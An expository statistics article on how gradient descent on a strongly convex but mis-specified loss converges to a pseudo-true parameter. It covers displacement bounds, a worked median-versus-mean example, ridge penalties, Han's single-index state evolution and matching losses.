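# Can a strongly convex loss converge to the wrong parameter when it does not match the statistical model?

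## What strong convexity guarantees and what it leaves open

A loss is a formula that scores how badly a candidate parameter fits an observation. To estimate the parameter, a computer adjusts it step by step until the average loss stops falling. A strongly convex loss curves upward everywhere by at least a fixed amount, so it has exactly one lowest point, or minimiser, and the standard algorithm, gradient descent, reaches it quickly from any start. That minimiser can still be the wrong parameter, because its position depends on both the loss and the data. The question in this form comes from an appendix by the statistician Qiyang Han. Han (2025), in *Long-Time Dynamics and Universality of Nonconvex Gradient Descent*, proves that gradient descent on a strongly convex loss "misaligned with the statistical model" converges to a multiple of the true parameter, not necessarily the true parameter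 itself.

### Terms

The population risk of a parameter θ is its expected loss, R(θ) = E[ℓ(θ, Z)], where ℓ is the loss and Z is a random observation from the distribution that produces the data. We cannot compute R exactly from a finite sample, so in practice we minimise the empirical risk, which is the average loss over the sample.

The true parameter, θ⋆, is the value that generated the data or, in some problems, the quantity the user wants. The pseudo-true parameter, θ†, minimises the population risk, and training converges to it given enough data and steps. The term is most common in work on wrong models, where no parameter value reproduces the distribution of the data, but the definition needs only a loss and a distribution, as in *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (2026). *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes the pseudo-true parameter as "the actual target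 of the fitting procedure", and as a dangerous target if the scientific question concerned some other parameter. The difference θ† − θ⋆ is the displacement, and a loss is misaligned if its displacement is nonzero under the model that generates the data.

Two numbers describe the curvature. The risk is strongly convex with constant m > 0 if, for every pair of points,

R(θ′) ≥ R(θ) + ∇R(θ)·(θ′ − θ) + (m/2)‖θ′ − θ‖².

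In words, the graph lies above each of its tangents by at least a parabola of curvature m. The risk is smooth with constant L if its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved: ‖∇R(θ′) − ∇R(θ)‖ ≤ L‖θ′ − θ‖. For a function with second derivatives, the two conditions together mean that every eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of those derivatives, lies between m and L at every point. Half the squared error in one dimension, ½(θ − z)², has second derivative 1 everywhere, so m = L = 1.

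### Why gradient descent reaches the minimiser

Gradient descent repeats the update θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − γ∇R(θₜ), where γ is a constant step size of at most 1/L. The full-batch version uses all the data at every step, so its gradient has no sampling noise, which would introduce its own biases.

At θ† the gradient is zero, so the update leaves θ† where it is. Anywhere else, the difference between ∇R(θₜ) and ∇R(θ†) equals H(θₜ − θ†), where H is the average of the Hessian along the line joining the two points. Subtracting θ† from both sides of the update gives

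θₜ₊₁ − θ† = (I − γH)(θₜ − θ†).

The eigenvalues of H lie between m and L, so those of I − γH lie between 0 and 1 − γm. Each step therefore multiplies the distance to θ† by at most 1 − γm, and after t steps

‖θₜ − θ†‖ ≤ (1 − γm)ᵗ ‖θ₀ − θ†‖.

Garrigos and Gower (2023) give a version of this proof, and another that doesn't use second derivatives, in *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods*. The speed depends on the condition number L/m. If L/m = 100 and γ = 1/L, each step removes at least 1% of the remaining distance, so 688 steps are enough to cut it by a factor of 1,000. The lecture notes *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (2026) show that the longer step 2/(m + L) improves the factor by which the distance shrinks at each step to (L − m)/(L + m), and that this rate is the best possible on quadratic functions. In the example above, the longer step would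 reduce the 688 steps to 346.

This proof does not involve the true parameter. It uses only the fact that the gradient vanishes at θ†. The same algebra applies to the empirical risk, with the sample's own minimiser in place of θ†, and Chen (2025) states the theorem in that form in *An introduction on basic learning theories of M-estimation*. The hypotheses can hold even for a loss that ignores the data. For any vector v, the loss ½‖θ − v‖² is strongly convex and smooth with m = L = 1, the smallest possible ratio L/m, and gradient descent converges to v at the guaranteed rate.

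### When the minimiser is the true parameter

For estimation by minimising a loss, Dimitriadis, Fissler and Ziegel (2022), in *Characterizing M-estimators*, state the core condition for arriving at the right answer: the expected loss must be strictly lower at the true parameter than at every other value. Checking that over all values can be laborious. With a differentiable, strongly convex risk it reduces to a check at one point, because such a risk has a single place where its gradient vanishes. The minimiser is the true parameter exactly when

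∇R(θ⋆) = E[∇ℓ(θ⋆, Z)] = 0.

Statisticians call this property Fisher consistency. It means that the procedure returns the true value when applied to the entire population instead of a sample. The condition is useful only if it holds for every θ⋆ the model allows, since the user does not know which one is true.

Maximum likelihood has the property whenever the model is correct. Its loss is minus the logarithm of the density p(z; θ). A density integrates to 1 for every θ, so the derivative of that integral with respect to θ is zero. Under mild conditions, that derivative equals the expected gradient of log p(Z; θ) when the data come from p(·; θ). The argument requires the density in the loss to be the same as the density that generates the data. If they differ, the expected gradient need not be zero.

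A small change to a correct loss can make it converge to the wrong parameter. *Robust M-Estimation for Spliced Power-Law Models Under Cusp-Type Non-Regularity* (2026) deals with the point where a distribution switches from one power law to another. On a logarithmic scale, the density has a cusp at the switch and decays exponentially on either side. The score, meaning the gradient of the log-likelihood, jumps at the cusp, and its expectation at the true switch point is zero. The robust method replaces the jump with a straight ramp. With decay rates of 1 below the switch and 2 above it, and a ramp that extends one unit to each side, the paper's formula gives an expected score of 0.133 at the true switch point. The expected score there is zero only if the two decay rates are equal.

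One can also correct a gradient whose expectation is not zero at the true parameter. In spatial regression, the outcome in one place depends on outcomes in neighbouring places, which are correlated with the error term. As a result, the expectation of the obvious estimating equation is not zero at the true parameter. *Robust spatial scalar-on-function regression* (2026) adds a bias correction that makes the expectation zero there. Deriving such a correction requires a model of how the data arise, and the curvature of the loss does not help with this.

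### How far off the minimiser can be

If the expected gradient at the true parameter θ⋆ is not zero, its norm g = ‖∇R(θ⋆)‖ bounds the displacement distance d = ‖θ† − θ⋆‖ from above and below.

Smoothness gives a lower limit on d, the distance between θ† and θ⋆. The gradient is zero at θ† and has length g at θ⋆, and it can change by at most Ld between them, so d ≥ g/L.

Strong convexity gives the upper limit. It implies that (∇R(θ⋆) − ∇R(θ†))·(θ⋆ − θ†) is at least md². The left side is at most gd, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and dividing by d leaves g ≥ md. Together:

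g/L ≤ ‖θ† − θ⋆‖ ≤ g/m.

Strong convexity still helps when the loss is wrong, because more curvature lowers the maximum error for a given gradient magnitude g at the true parameter. But the lower limit on the error is above zero whenever g is, so no finite amount of curvature removes it. Raising the curvature can also change g. For example, multiplying the loss by ten multiplies m, L and g by ten and leaves the minimiser where it was.

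### Waiting times: a median sought with squared error

Suppose waiting times T follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, so the chance of waiting longer than x is e^(−x). The user wants the median, the time by which half of all waits are over. Solving e^(−x) = ½ gives a median of ln 2, about 0.693. The user fits a single number θ by minimizing half the squared error, ½(θ − T)², averaged over the waiting times.

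The variance of T is 1, so the population risk is R(θ) = ½(θ − 1)² + ½, which is minimized at the mean, 1. Gradient descent starting from θ₀ = 0 with step size 0.1 has the update θₜ₊₁ = 0.9θₜ + 0.1, which gives θₜ = 1 − 0.9ᵗ.

| Step | Iterate | Population risk | Distance from the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.693 |
| 5 | 0.410 | 0.674 | 0.284 |
| 11 | 0.686 | 0.549 | 0.007 |
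| 12 | 0.718 | 0.540 | 0.024 |
| 22 | 0.902 | 0.505 | 0.208 |
| 50 | 0.995 | 0.500 | 0.302 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.307 |

The iterate passes the median between steps 11 and 12 and converges to 1. After step 11, every step lowers the population risk but moves the estimate further from the median, so someone watching only the loss would see nothing wrong. Stopping at step 11 would have given nearly the right answer, but only by luck, because from a start at 2 the iterates are 1 + 0.9ᵗ, which never come within 0.307 of the median. The gradient at the median is 0.693 − 1 = −0.307, and since m = L = 1, the lower and upper bounds on the displacement are equal, so its size is exactly 0.307.

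Minimizing the expected absolute error, |θ − T|, would have given the median. For θ ≥ 0 this expectation is θ − 1 + 2e^(−θ), and its derivative, 1 − 2e^(−θ), is zero at θ = ln 2. But this risk is not strongly convex, because its second derivative, 2e^(−θ), approaches zero as θ grows, and the risk is linear for negative θ. The convergence guarantee therefore does not apply to absolute error, although it does apply to the loss that misses the median in this problem.

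Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, shows how much the choice of loss can change which forecast is best. In a simulation of a volatile asset price, whose value each day is the square of a normal variable with variance σ², the best forecast is σ² under squared error, 0.455σ² under absolute error and 2.366σ² under relative error (the miss divided by the forecast). Gneiting compared a statistician who knew σ² and forecast the mean with a pessimist who forecast 0.05 every day and an optimist who always forecast 5. Over 100,000 forecasts, the pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error than the statistician, 0.96 against 0.97, and the optimist had the lowest relative error. Gneiting recommends either naming the target first and then using a loss that the target minimises, or announcing the loss and accepting whatever minimises it.

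Whether a loss is misaligned depends on both the loss and the distribution, so squared error can still be suitable for estimating a median. If the waiting times had a symmetric distribution, their mean and median would be equal, and minimizing squared error would recover both. Dimitriadis and colleagues make the same point about symmetric distributions.

### A penalty that supplies the curvature and moves the minimiser

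Many useful losses are convex but not strongly convex, and the usual fix is to add a ridge penalty, (λ/2)‖θ‖² with λ > 0. Garrigos and Gower point out that this makes any convex function strongly convex. The penalty also changes the function that gradient descent minimises.

Take the waiting times again, but let the user want the mean, so that θ⋆ = E[T] and half the squared error is the right loss. With the penalty the risk is ½(θ − θ⋆)² + (λ/2)θ² plus a constant. Its derivative, θ − θ⋆ + λθ, is zero at

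θ† = θ⋆/(1 + λ).

With θ⋆ = 1 and λ = 0.1, the fit converges to 0.909. The penalty raises both m and L to 1 + λ, so at step size 0.1 the distance to the minimiser is multiplied by 0.89 at each step instead of 0.9. Convergence is faster, but the minimiser is no longer the true parameter. In the two-sided bound, the penalty adds λ to the curvature and increases the size of the gradient at the true parameter from zero to λθ⋆.

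In practice people often choose a small λ, or reduce it as the sample grows, and the displacement then shrinks too. That works here because squared error is itself curved. If the original risk is completely flat along some coordinate, the data carry no information about that coordinate, and the penalty alone sets it to zero for every positive λ, however small. The minimiser is still guaranteed to be unique.

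An exception arises for the user who wants the median if λ = 1/ln 2 − 1, about 0.443. The penalised minimiser is then 0.693 times the mean. The median of an exponential distribution is always 0.693 times its mean, so the penalised loss is Fisher consistent for the median across the whole exponential family. The two departures from the right loss cancel only while the waiting times are exponential. For most other distributions, the same λ gives neither the median nor any other quantity of particular interest.

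### Three gaps between the output and the truth

Suppose gradient descent has run for t steps on n observations. Let θ̂ be the minimiser of the empirical risk on that sample. The total error splits into three pieces:

θₜ − θ⋆ = (θₜ − θ̂) + (θ̂ − θ†) + (θ† − θ⋆).

The difference θₜ − θ̂ comes from stopping the optimisation after t steps, and it shrinks geometrically as t grows. The difference θ̂ − θ† comes from having finite data, and under the regularity conditions that Chen lists it shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, whether or not the model is correct. The displacement θ† − θ⋆ does not depend on t or n, so more steps or more data will not reduce it.

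With 10,000 exponential waiting times and 100 optimisation steps from zero, the optimisation error is about 0.00003 and the sampling error is typically about 0.01. The displacement from the median is 0.307, or about thirty standard errors. Even with only 100 observations, the standard error would be 0.1 and the displacement about three standard errors, so an ordinary 95% confidence interval around the estimate would usually miss the median. More data would narrow the interval around 1.

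A well-known division of error in learning theory also has three parts, but none of them covers the displacement. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) splits the error of a trained network into optimisation error, statistical error and approximation error. The last is the shortfall of the best network in the chosen class against the best possible predictor. All three are differences in the training loss, and "best possible" means best by that same loss. In the waiting-time problem there are no inputs to predict from, so every predictor is a constant. The class of constants includes the one that minimises expected squared error, so the approximation error is zero. With unlimited data and unlimited steps, the optimisation and statistical errors would also fall to zero, but the estimate would still be 0.307 from the median.

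How much this matters depends on how the estimate will be used. Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026), in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, quote the econometrician Halbert White's 1982 warning that an estimator's limit "may or may not be consistent for particular parameters of interest", and then ask when a rational decision-maker should act on the pseudo-true value anyway. For the linear problems they study, with the data distribution known exactly, they find this rational only in special cases. The decision-maker must believe beforehand that the model's errors are negligible, and small changes to that belief overturn the conclusion. As a partial remedy, they offer a confidence interval centred on the pseudo-true value whose width grows with the misfit that remains after the best fit. It relies on having more equations than unknowns, so that a wrong model cannot satisfy them all and the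 misfit can be measured. The waiting-time problem has one equation, θ = E[T], and one unknown, so θ = 1 satisfies it exactly and leaves no misfit to measure.

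## Squared loss fitted to a nonlinear response

The waiting-time problem had a single unknown number, whereas Han's appendix treats regression, where the parameter is a vector that can have hundreds of entries. The appendix's main result is an exact formula for where gradient descent ends. With many observations and well-behaved inputs, the limit is a multiple of the true parameter, usually with the wrong length. Most of Han's paper concerns nonconvex losses for which gradient descent does reach the true parameter. The appendix shows that convergence to the wrong parameter "occurs already in convex settings".

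### The model and the update

Suppose there are n observations, each with p inputs in a vector X. In a single-index model the response depends on the inputs only through one weighted sum:

Y = F(X·μ⋆, ξ).

Here μ⋆ is the true parameter, ξ is noise and F is a fixed function. The user chooses a loss ℓ(x, y) that compares the sum x = X·μ with the response y, and chooses it without regard to F. Full-batch gradient descent with step size γ then repeats

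μₜ = μₜ₋₁ − (γ/n) Σᵢ ℓ′(Xᵢ·μₜ₋₁, Yᵢ) Xᵢ,

where ℓ′ is the derivative of the loss in its first argument.

Han's theorem assumes that the inputs are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. They must also be sub-Gaussian, which means that extreme values are about as rare as under a normal distribution, and a constant K measures how rare. The assumptions about the loss use the function h(x, z, ξ) = ℓ′(x, F(z, ξ)), the derivative of the loss when the fitted sum is x and the true sum is z. This function and its derivatives up to fourth order must change at a rate of at most Λ and be no larger than Λ at x = z = 0. The loss must also be strongly convex, with curvature in x of at least 1/Λ everywhere.

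These conditions are mild for squared loss, ½(x − y)², but with additive noise they limit the size of the noise to roughly Λ. Normal noise is unbounded, so Λ would have to grow slowly with n.

### State evolution

Han tracks the random iterates with a sequence that has no sampling noise in it. Let Z be a vector of p independent standard normal variables. The state evolution starts at u₀ = μ₀ and follows

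uₜ = (1 − γτₜ₋₁)uₜ₋₁ + γδₜ₋₁μ⋆.

The numbers τ and δ are averages of the two slopes of h, taken at x = Z·uₜ₋₁ and z = Z·μ⋆:

τₜ₋₁ = E[∂h/∂x], δₜ₋₁ = −E[∂h/∂z].

Each step shrinks the current vector by an amount that τ sets, then adds a multiple of μ⋆ that δ sets. Whatever the starting vector contributed fades away, and only the multiple of μ⋆ remains. If τ and δ settle at values τ* and δ*, the vector must satisfy u = (1 − γτ*)u + γδ*μ⋆, so u = (δ*/τ*)μ⋆. Putting this u back into the two averages gives the fixed-point equations:

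τ* = E[∂h/∂x] and δ* = −E[∂h/∂z], both taken at x = (δ*/τ*)Z·μ⋆ and z = Z·μ⋆.

Theorem A.1 states that these equations have exactly one solution. It also states that for a step size below a fixed fraction of 1/Λ,

‖uₜ − (δ*/τ*)μ⋆‖ ≤ (1 − γ/(2Λ))ᵗ ‖μ₀ − (δ*/τ*)μ⋆‖.

The pseudo-true parameter is therefore (δ*/τ*)μ⋆, and it equals μ⋆ only if δ* = τ* (or if μ⋆ is zero).

### Why the limit is a multiple of the true parameter

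The proof rests on an identity for normal variables. The standard normal density has slope −g times its own height at g, so integrating by parts gives E[G f(G)] = E[f′(G)] for a standard normal G and any reasonably smooth f. Applied to each coordinate of Z, the identity turns the gradient of the population risk into a combination of two vectors:

∇R(u) = E[h(Z·u, Z·μ⋆, ξ) Z] = τu − δμ⋆.

The state-evolution update, u − γ(τu − δμ⋆), is exactly a step of gradient descent on R, the population risk with normal inputs.

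The risk R is strongly convex, because its curvature along any vector v is E[ℓ″·(Z·v)²], which is at least ‖v‖²/Λ since ℓ″ is at least 1/Λ. R therefore has one minimiser u, which satisfies τu = δμ⋆. Since τ is at least 1/Λ, it is positive, and the minimiser is (δ/τ)μ⋆. The fixed-point equations have only one solution, because a second would give a second point where the gradient of R is zero, and a strongly convex function has at most one.

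Han bounds the convergence speed with a textbook result in which the squared distance is multiplied by at most 1 − γ/Λ at each step. Taking square roots gives the theorem's factor of 1 − γ/(2Λ). The averaged-Hessian argument from the previous section gives 1 − γ/Λ for the distance itself, so convergence is about twice as fast as the theorem states.

Geometry also explains why the minimizer keeps the direction of μ⋆. With normal inputs, the part of Z perpendicular to μ⋆ is independent of Z·μ⋆, and therefore of the response, so it averages out of the gradient at any point on the line through the origin and μ⋆. Older results on recovering the direction of μ⋆ use the same property. For some other input distributions, the minimizer's direction is wrong too.

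### From the population to a sample

Real data are finite and rarely normal, so the theorem has a second half. It requires n/p, the number of observations per dimension, to be at least c₀ times the larger of K² and log n. Then, with probability at least 1 − n⁻¹⁰⁰ and for every step t up to n¹⁰⁰,

√(min(p, n/p)) · ‖μₜ − uₜ‖ ≤ (KΛS · log n · min(1/γ, t))^c₁.

The proof does not specify the constants c₀ and c₁. The same bound also applies to the largest fitted sum |Xᵢ·μₜ|, so no observation gets an extreme prediction.

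The distance between the real iterates and the state evolution therefore shrinks like 1/√(n/p) or 1/√p, whichever is larger. The first rate reflects sampling error, and Han notes that it is optimal up to logarithmic factors. The second comes from treating non-normal inputs as normal. If n grows only in proportion to p, the theorem does not apply, and the iterates do not concentrate around any fixed vector.

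The factor S is 1 + √p(‖μ₀‖∞ + ‖μ⋆‖∞), where ‖·‖∞ is the largest entry in absolute value. S is moderate when the vectors spread their weight over many coordinates, because X·μ⋆ is then a sum of many small terms and is close to normal by the central limit theorem. If μ⋆ has all its weight on one coordinate, S grows like √p and the bound can become useless. An example shows that this is a real effect and not only a weakness of the proof. Suppose every input is +1 or −1 with equal chance, μ⋆ = (1, 0, …, 0), and the average response is 2Φ(X·μ⋆) − 1, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Squared loss then converges to E[XY], which is 0.683μ⋆, while the formula for normal inputs gives 0.564μ⋆. Adding observations or dimensions does not remove this difference.

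Strong convexity also keeps the approximation errors from accumulating. Each step adds a small discrepancy between μₜ and uₜ, and each later step shrinks it, so the total is a geometric series of size about Λ/γ, however long the run. For a general nonconvex loss, Han's basic bound is useful only for a number of steps of order log p, since gradient descent may be diverging. With strong convexity, the prediction that gradient descent converges to (δ*/τ*)μ⋆ is reliable for essentially unlimited time.

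### A response that levels off

For squared loss the equations simplify. The derivative is h = x − F(z, ξ), so τ* = 1 and

δ* = E[F′(Z·μ⋆, ξ)],

the average slope of the response. The risk is ½‖μ − δ*μ⋆‖² plus a constant, so a single step of size 1 would reach its minimiser.

Take the response F(z) = 2Φ(z) − 1 plus noise. It rises steeply near zero and levels off at −1 and 1. Its slope is twice the normal density, and averaging that over Z·μ⋆, a normal variable with standard deviation |μ⋆|, gives

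δ* = √(2 / (π(1 + |μ⋆|²))).

δ* is 0.564 when |μ⋆| = 1 and 0.252 when |μ⋆| = 3. It is smaller for longer parameters because more of the sums fall where the response is flat. Starting from 0 with step size 0.1, the state evolution is uₜ = δ*(1 − 0.9ᵗ)μ⋆.

| Step | Multiple of μ⋆, length 1 | Distance from μ⋆ | Multiple of μ⋆, length 3 | Distance from μ⋆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 3.000 |
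| 1 | 0.056 | 0.944 | 0.025 | 2.924 |
| 5 | 0.231 | 0.769 | 0.103 | 2.690 |
| 10 | 0.367 | 0.633 | 0.164 | 2.507 |
| 20 | 0.496 | 0.504 | 0.222 | 2.335 |
| 50 | 0.561 | 0.439 | 0.251 | 2.247 |
| 100 | 0.564 | 0.436 | 0.252 | 2.243 |

In the waiting-time problem, the iterates passed the true parameter before converging to the wrong value. Here, iterates that start at 0 move steadily toward μ⋆ but converge short of it, so early stopping would not have helped. Starting at μ⋆ doesn't help either. With |μ⋆| = 1, the first step moves the iterate from μ⋆ to 0.956μ⋆, and after 50 steps it is at 0.566μ⋆.

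The linear fit can look good even when it converges to the wrong parameter. With |μ⋆| = 1 and normal inputs, the noiseless response is uniform between −1 and 1, so its variance is 1/3. The linear fit explains 1/π ≈ 0.318 of that 1/3, or about 95%. The fitted vector is therefore fine as a rough linear predictor, but using it as an estimate of μ⋆ gives wrong predictions. For an observation with X·μ⋆ = 1, the true average response is 0.683, but putting the fitted vector into the true response curve gives 2Φ(0.564) − 1 = 0.427.

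Sampling error is small compared with the asymptotic bias. With 10,000 observations, 100 inputs and noise of variance 0.1, the least-squares estimate is typically about 0.034 from its limit, which is 0.436 from μ⋆.

Someone who knows the response curve and knows that the inputs are normal can undo the shrinkage. The length of the fitted vector is q = δ*|μ⋆|, and solving for the true length gives |μ⋆|² = πq²/(2 − πq²). But q cannot exceed √(2/π), about 0.798. True lengths of 3 and 10 give fitted lengths of 0.757 and 0.794, so near this limit a small error in q produces a much larger error in the recovered length. Overestimating q by 1% makes the recovered length about 12% too large at |μ⋆| = 3, compared with 2% at |μ⋆| = 1.

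Squared loss can also converge to a parameter that is too long instead of too short. The response z + sin z has average slope 1 + e^(−|μ⋆|²/2), so at |μ⋆| = 1 squared loss converges to 1.607μ⋆.

### Responses that cancel or reverse

If F(z) = cos z, the slope −sin z averages to zero over a symmetric distribution, so δ* = 0 and the limit is the zero vector whatever μ⋆ is. With step size 0.1, the state evolution decays by 10% per step from any starting point. The theorem's assumptions all hold, and the loss is as strongly convex as before.

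The data still contain information about μ⋆, since observations with a large |X·μ⋆| have different responses from those with a small one, but a linear fit can't use it. A response curve can be expanded in Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated with each other under a normal distribution, and squared loss on X·μ picks up only the degree-one term. The curve's information exponent is the lowest degree above zero that appears in the expansion. For cosine the exponent is 2, so the degree-one term is missing. *Universality of high-dimensional scaling limits of stochastic gradient descent* (2025) describes a large literature relating this exponent to the amount of data that stochastic gradient descent, which uses one or a few observations per step, needs in single-index models.

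Han's theorem states that the solution has δ* ≥ 0, but this is false for the response F(z) = −z with squared loss. In that case h = x + z, so τ* = 1 and δ* = −1. The limit is −μ⋆, because the best linear predictor of −X·μ⋆ has weights −μ⋆. The error arises because the proof defines δ* as minus an average slope of h and never establishes the sign of that average. The existence, uniqueness and convergence arguments still hold unchanged if δ* may be any real number. For squared loss, δ* ≥ 0 whenever the response never decreases.

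### The right target without convexity

The main part of Han's paper uses a different loss, ½(φ(x) − y)². It models the response as Y = φ(X·μ⋆) + ξ, where the known link function φ turns the weighted sum X·μ⋆ into the expected response. At μ⋆, the residual φ(x) − y is only noise. If that noise has mean zero, the expected gradient is zero, so μ⋆ is a stationary point for any link function.

What this loss can lack is convexity. Its second derivative in x is

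φ′(x)² + (φ(x) − y)φ″(x),

and the second term can be negative enough to outweigh the first. An earlier paper by Han and Xiaocong Xu, *Gradient descent inference in empirical risk minimization* (2024), makes the point bluntly: even with a correctly specified model the problem "may exhibit arbitrary non-convexity", and gradient descent need not converge.

For the curve 2Φ − 1 the shape can be worked out exactly. Take |μ⋆| = 1 and look along the line of multiples aμ⋆. The slope of the population risk there is

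(2/π)/(1 + a²) · [a/√(1 + 2a²) − 1/√(2 + a²)],

which is zero only at a = 1. The slope increases until a is about 1.85 and then falls towards zero, so beyond that point the risk curves downward. A start at 10μ⋆ would face a slope of only 0.004.

Han proves that gradient descent still converges to μ⋆ on this problem, up to statistical error, for smooth links whose slope is bounded away from zero on every bounded interval, including 2Φ − 1. The guaranteed speed depends on the square of the smallest slope on an interval that, for a start at 0, runs from −6 to 6. At the ends of that interval the slope of 2Φ − 1 is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸, so the guaranteed reduction in distance per step is at best a fraction of order 10⁻¹⁷. The population iterates converge much faster than this, reaching 0.912μ⋆ after ten steps with step size 1. On the same data, the loss with the far stronger guarantee converges to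 0.564μ⋆ instead of μ⋆.

Other links make the search harder. In phase retrieval the response is the square of X·μ⋆, so the sign of μ⋆ cannot be recovered and success means reaching μ⋆ or −μ⋆. As with cosine, squared loss on X·μ has its minimum at zero. The link-based loss has its minima at μ⋆ and −μ⋆, but it also has other stationary points, including zero. A random start has a correlation of only about 1/√p with μ⋆, and this correlation grows exponentially over a number of steps of order log p before the iterates approach μ⋆ or −μ⋆. For non-normal inputs, Han's proof also requires n to be somewhat larger than p² and the inputs to have zero third moment (no skew). In simulations with 3,000 observations, inputs of ±1 behaved like normal inputs at 50 dimensions but not at 100, and skewed exponential inputs behaved differently even at 50.

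Without assumptions on the data, squared loss combined with a bounded link such as the logistic function can have exponentially many local minima in the dimension. In *Exponentially many local minima for single neurons*, Auer, Herbster and Warmuth built sets of n examples in p dimensions on which the error has at least ⌊n/p⌋ᵖ separate local minima. Ten examples in two dimensions are enough for 25. Their construction places new examples where the link has already flattened for the old ones, so that each group keeps its own minima when the errors are added. It also requires that no parameter fit all the examples exactly. They show that if one does, every minimum is global. These results don't contradict Han, whose inputs are random and whose observations far outnumber the dimensions, but they show how much Han's result depends on those conditions.

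### The matching loss

The gradient of the link-based squared loss for one observation is (φ(x) − y)φ′(x)X. The residual gives it the right target, and the factor φ′(x) causes both the nonconvexity and the flat regions, because it nearly vanishes where the link levels off. The matching loss removes that factor. Let Ψ be a function whose derivative is φ, and define

ℓ(x, y) = Ψ(x) − xy.

The loss has derivative φ(x) − y in x and second derivative φ′(x). If the link φ never decreases, the second derivative is never negative, so the loss is convex. Auer and colleagues introduced this construction for any differentiable increasing link. The identity link gives squared loss, up to a term that doesn't involve the parameter, and the logistic link gives cross-entropy, the loss used in logistic regression.

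The expected matching loss is also minimised at the true parameter, μ⋆. When the average response given X is φ(X·μ⋆), the expected gradient at μ⋆ is E[(φ(X·μ⋆) − Y)X], which is zero. This step requires no assumption about the distribution of the inputs, whereas Han's theorem relies on sums that behave like normal variables. Hu, Tian and Yang (2024), in *Omnipredicting Single-Index Models with Multi-Index Models*, prove the corresponding fact for a single prediction: if the label is 1 with probability q, any x with φ(x) = q minimises the expected matching loss.

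The table compares the three losses on the same problem, with response curve 2Φ − 1, normal inputs and |μ⋆| = 1. Each run starts at 0 and uses step size 1. Entries are multiples of μ⋆.

| Step | Squared loss on X·μ | Squared loss through the link | Matching loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.564 | 0.450 | 0.564 |
| 2 | 0.564 | 0.606 | 0.736 |
| 5 | 0.564 | 0.798 | 0.919 |
| 10 | 0.564 | 0.912 | 0.986 |
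| 20 | 0.564 | 0.979 | 0.999 |
| 50 | 0.564 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The first step is the same for squared loss on X·μ and the matching loss, because both predictions start at 0. Squared loss has converged after that step, but updates under the matching loss continue, using the difference between the response and φ(X·μ).

Using the matching loss gives up strong convexity over the whole space. For this link and normal inputs, the smallest curvature of the matching risk at a parameter of length r is √(2/π)/(1 + r²)^(3/2). This is 0.798 at length 0, 0.282 at length 1, 0.025 at length 3 and 0.0008 at length 10, so no positive lower bound holds everywhere. Gradient descent started at 0 still converges geometrically in this example. With a suitable step size, gradient descent on a smooth convex function never moves away from the minimiser, so the iterates stay within distance 1 of μ⋆. Their length therefore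 never exceeds 2, where the curvature is still at least 0.071.

With a finite sample, the empirical risk may have no minimiser. *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression* (2018) distinguishes two cases for losses of the logistic type. If the two classes overlap in every direction, the empirical risk is strongly convex on bounded sets and has a unique minimiser. If a plane separates the classes perfectly, lengthening a separating vector drives the risk towards zero, so no minimiser exists. A ridge penalty would make the risk strongly convex in both cases, but in the table's example a penalty with λ = 0.1 changes the limit of the matching loss from μ⋆ to 0.771μ⋆.

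Guarantees for the matching loss can hold without strong convexity if they concern predictions instead of parameters. *Efficient Learning of Generalized Linear and Single Index Models with Isotonic Regression* (2011) analyses an algorithm called GLM-tron, for a known nondecreasing link whose slope is at most 1 and inputs of length at most 1. If W bounds the length of μ⋆, then within a number of steps of order W√n, some iterate has a prediction error within order W/√n of the best possible predictor's, up to logarithmic factors. Neither bound depends on the dimension. *Agnostically Learning Single-Index Models using Omnipredictors* (2023) points out that GLM-tron is gradient descent with step size 1 on the matching loss. Such a prediction bound does not establish how well the algorithm recovers μ⋆, because quite different parameters give nearly the same predictions where the link is nearly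 flat.

For some links, the matching loss is strongly convex and also targets the true parameter. For example, the link x + ½ sin x has slope at least ½, so with normal inputs its matching loss is strongly convex over the whole space. Han's theorem covers this case too. With h = φ(x) − φ(z) − ξ, the fixed-point equations have the solution δ* = τ*, and the limit is μ⋆. The theorem therefore gives a general formula for the limit under strong convexity, and misalignment occurs when the two averages, δ* and τ*, differ.

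Seen this way, Han's squared-loss example is a matching loss built from the wrong link, the identity, on data with a different one. Convexity requires only that the link inside the loss never decreases. Aim depends on whether it is the link that produced the data. With normal inputs the consequences of any such mix-up are easy to compute, because the limit cμ⋆ must satisfy

c · E[ψ′(cZ·μ⋆)] = E[φ′(Z·μ⋆)],

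where ψ is the link in the loss and φ the true one. Suppose a label is 1 with probability Φ(X·μ⋆) and the user fits logistic regression. With |μ⋆| = 1, solving the equation numerically gives c ≈ 1.70. The parameter is off by 70%, yet the predicted probabilities are within about 0.01 of the true ones everywhere, because the logistic curve with its input multiplied by 1.70 almost coincides with Φ. Whether that counts as a failure depends on whether the user wanted μ⋆ or the probabilities.

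When the link is unknown, choosing a matching loss is a guess, and *Omniprediction with the Minimum Number of Linear Scores* (2026) notes that "different losses may have different optimal linear predictors". Hu and colleagues avoid the guess by training one predictor that competes with the best linear predictor for each matching loss whose link is increasing and suitably smooth. Their method assumes no particular relation between inputs and labels. It needs on the order of ε⁻⁴ samples to come within ε of the best linear predictor on all these losses. Its output is a collection of about ε⁻² single-index models, so there is no single parameter vector to compare with μ⋆.

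## When the direction is wrong as well as the scale

With normal inputs, squared loss recovered the line on which μ⋆ lies and usually got only the length wrong. The direction of μ⋆ is enough for many purposes because it shows which of two inputs has the larger weight, and by what factor. The statistician David Brillinger showed in 1982 that ordinary least squares finds this direction for normal inputs even when the response is nonlinear. Ker-Chau Li and Naihua Duan extended the result in 1989 to a wider class of inputs and to other convex losses. The result depends on a condition on the inputs. When that condition fails, minimizing a strongly convex loss can give the wrong relative weights too.

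### The linearity condition

Call the true weighted sum s = X·μ⋆ the index. Suppose that the inputs have mean zero and an invertible covariance matrix Σ, and that the response depends on them only through s and independent noise. The condition is that the average input vector, among observations with the same index, is proportional to that index:

E[X | s] = s·b for some fixed vector b.

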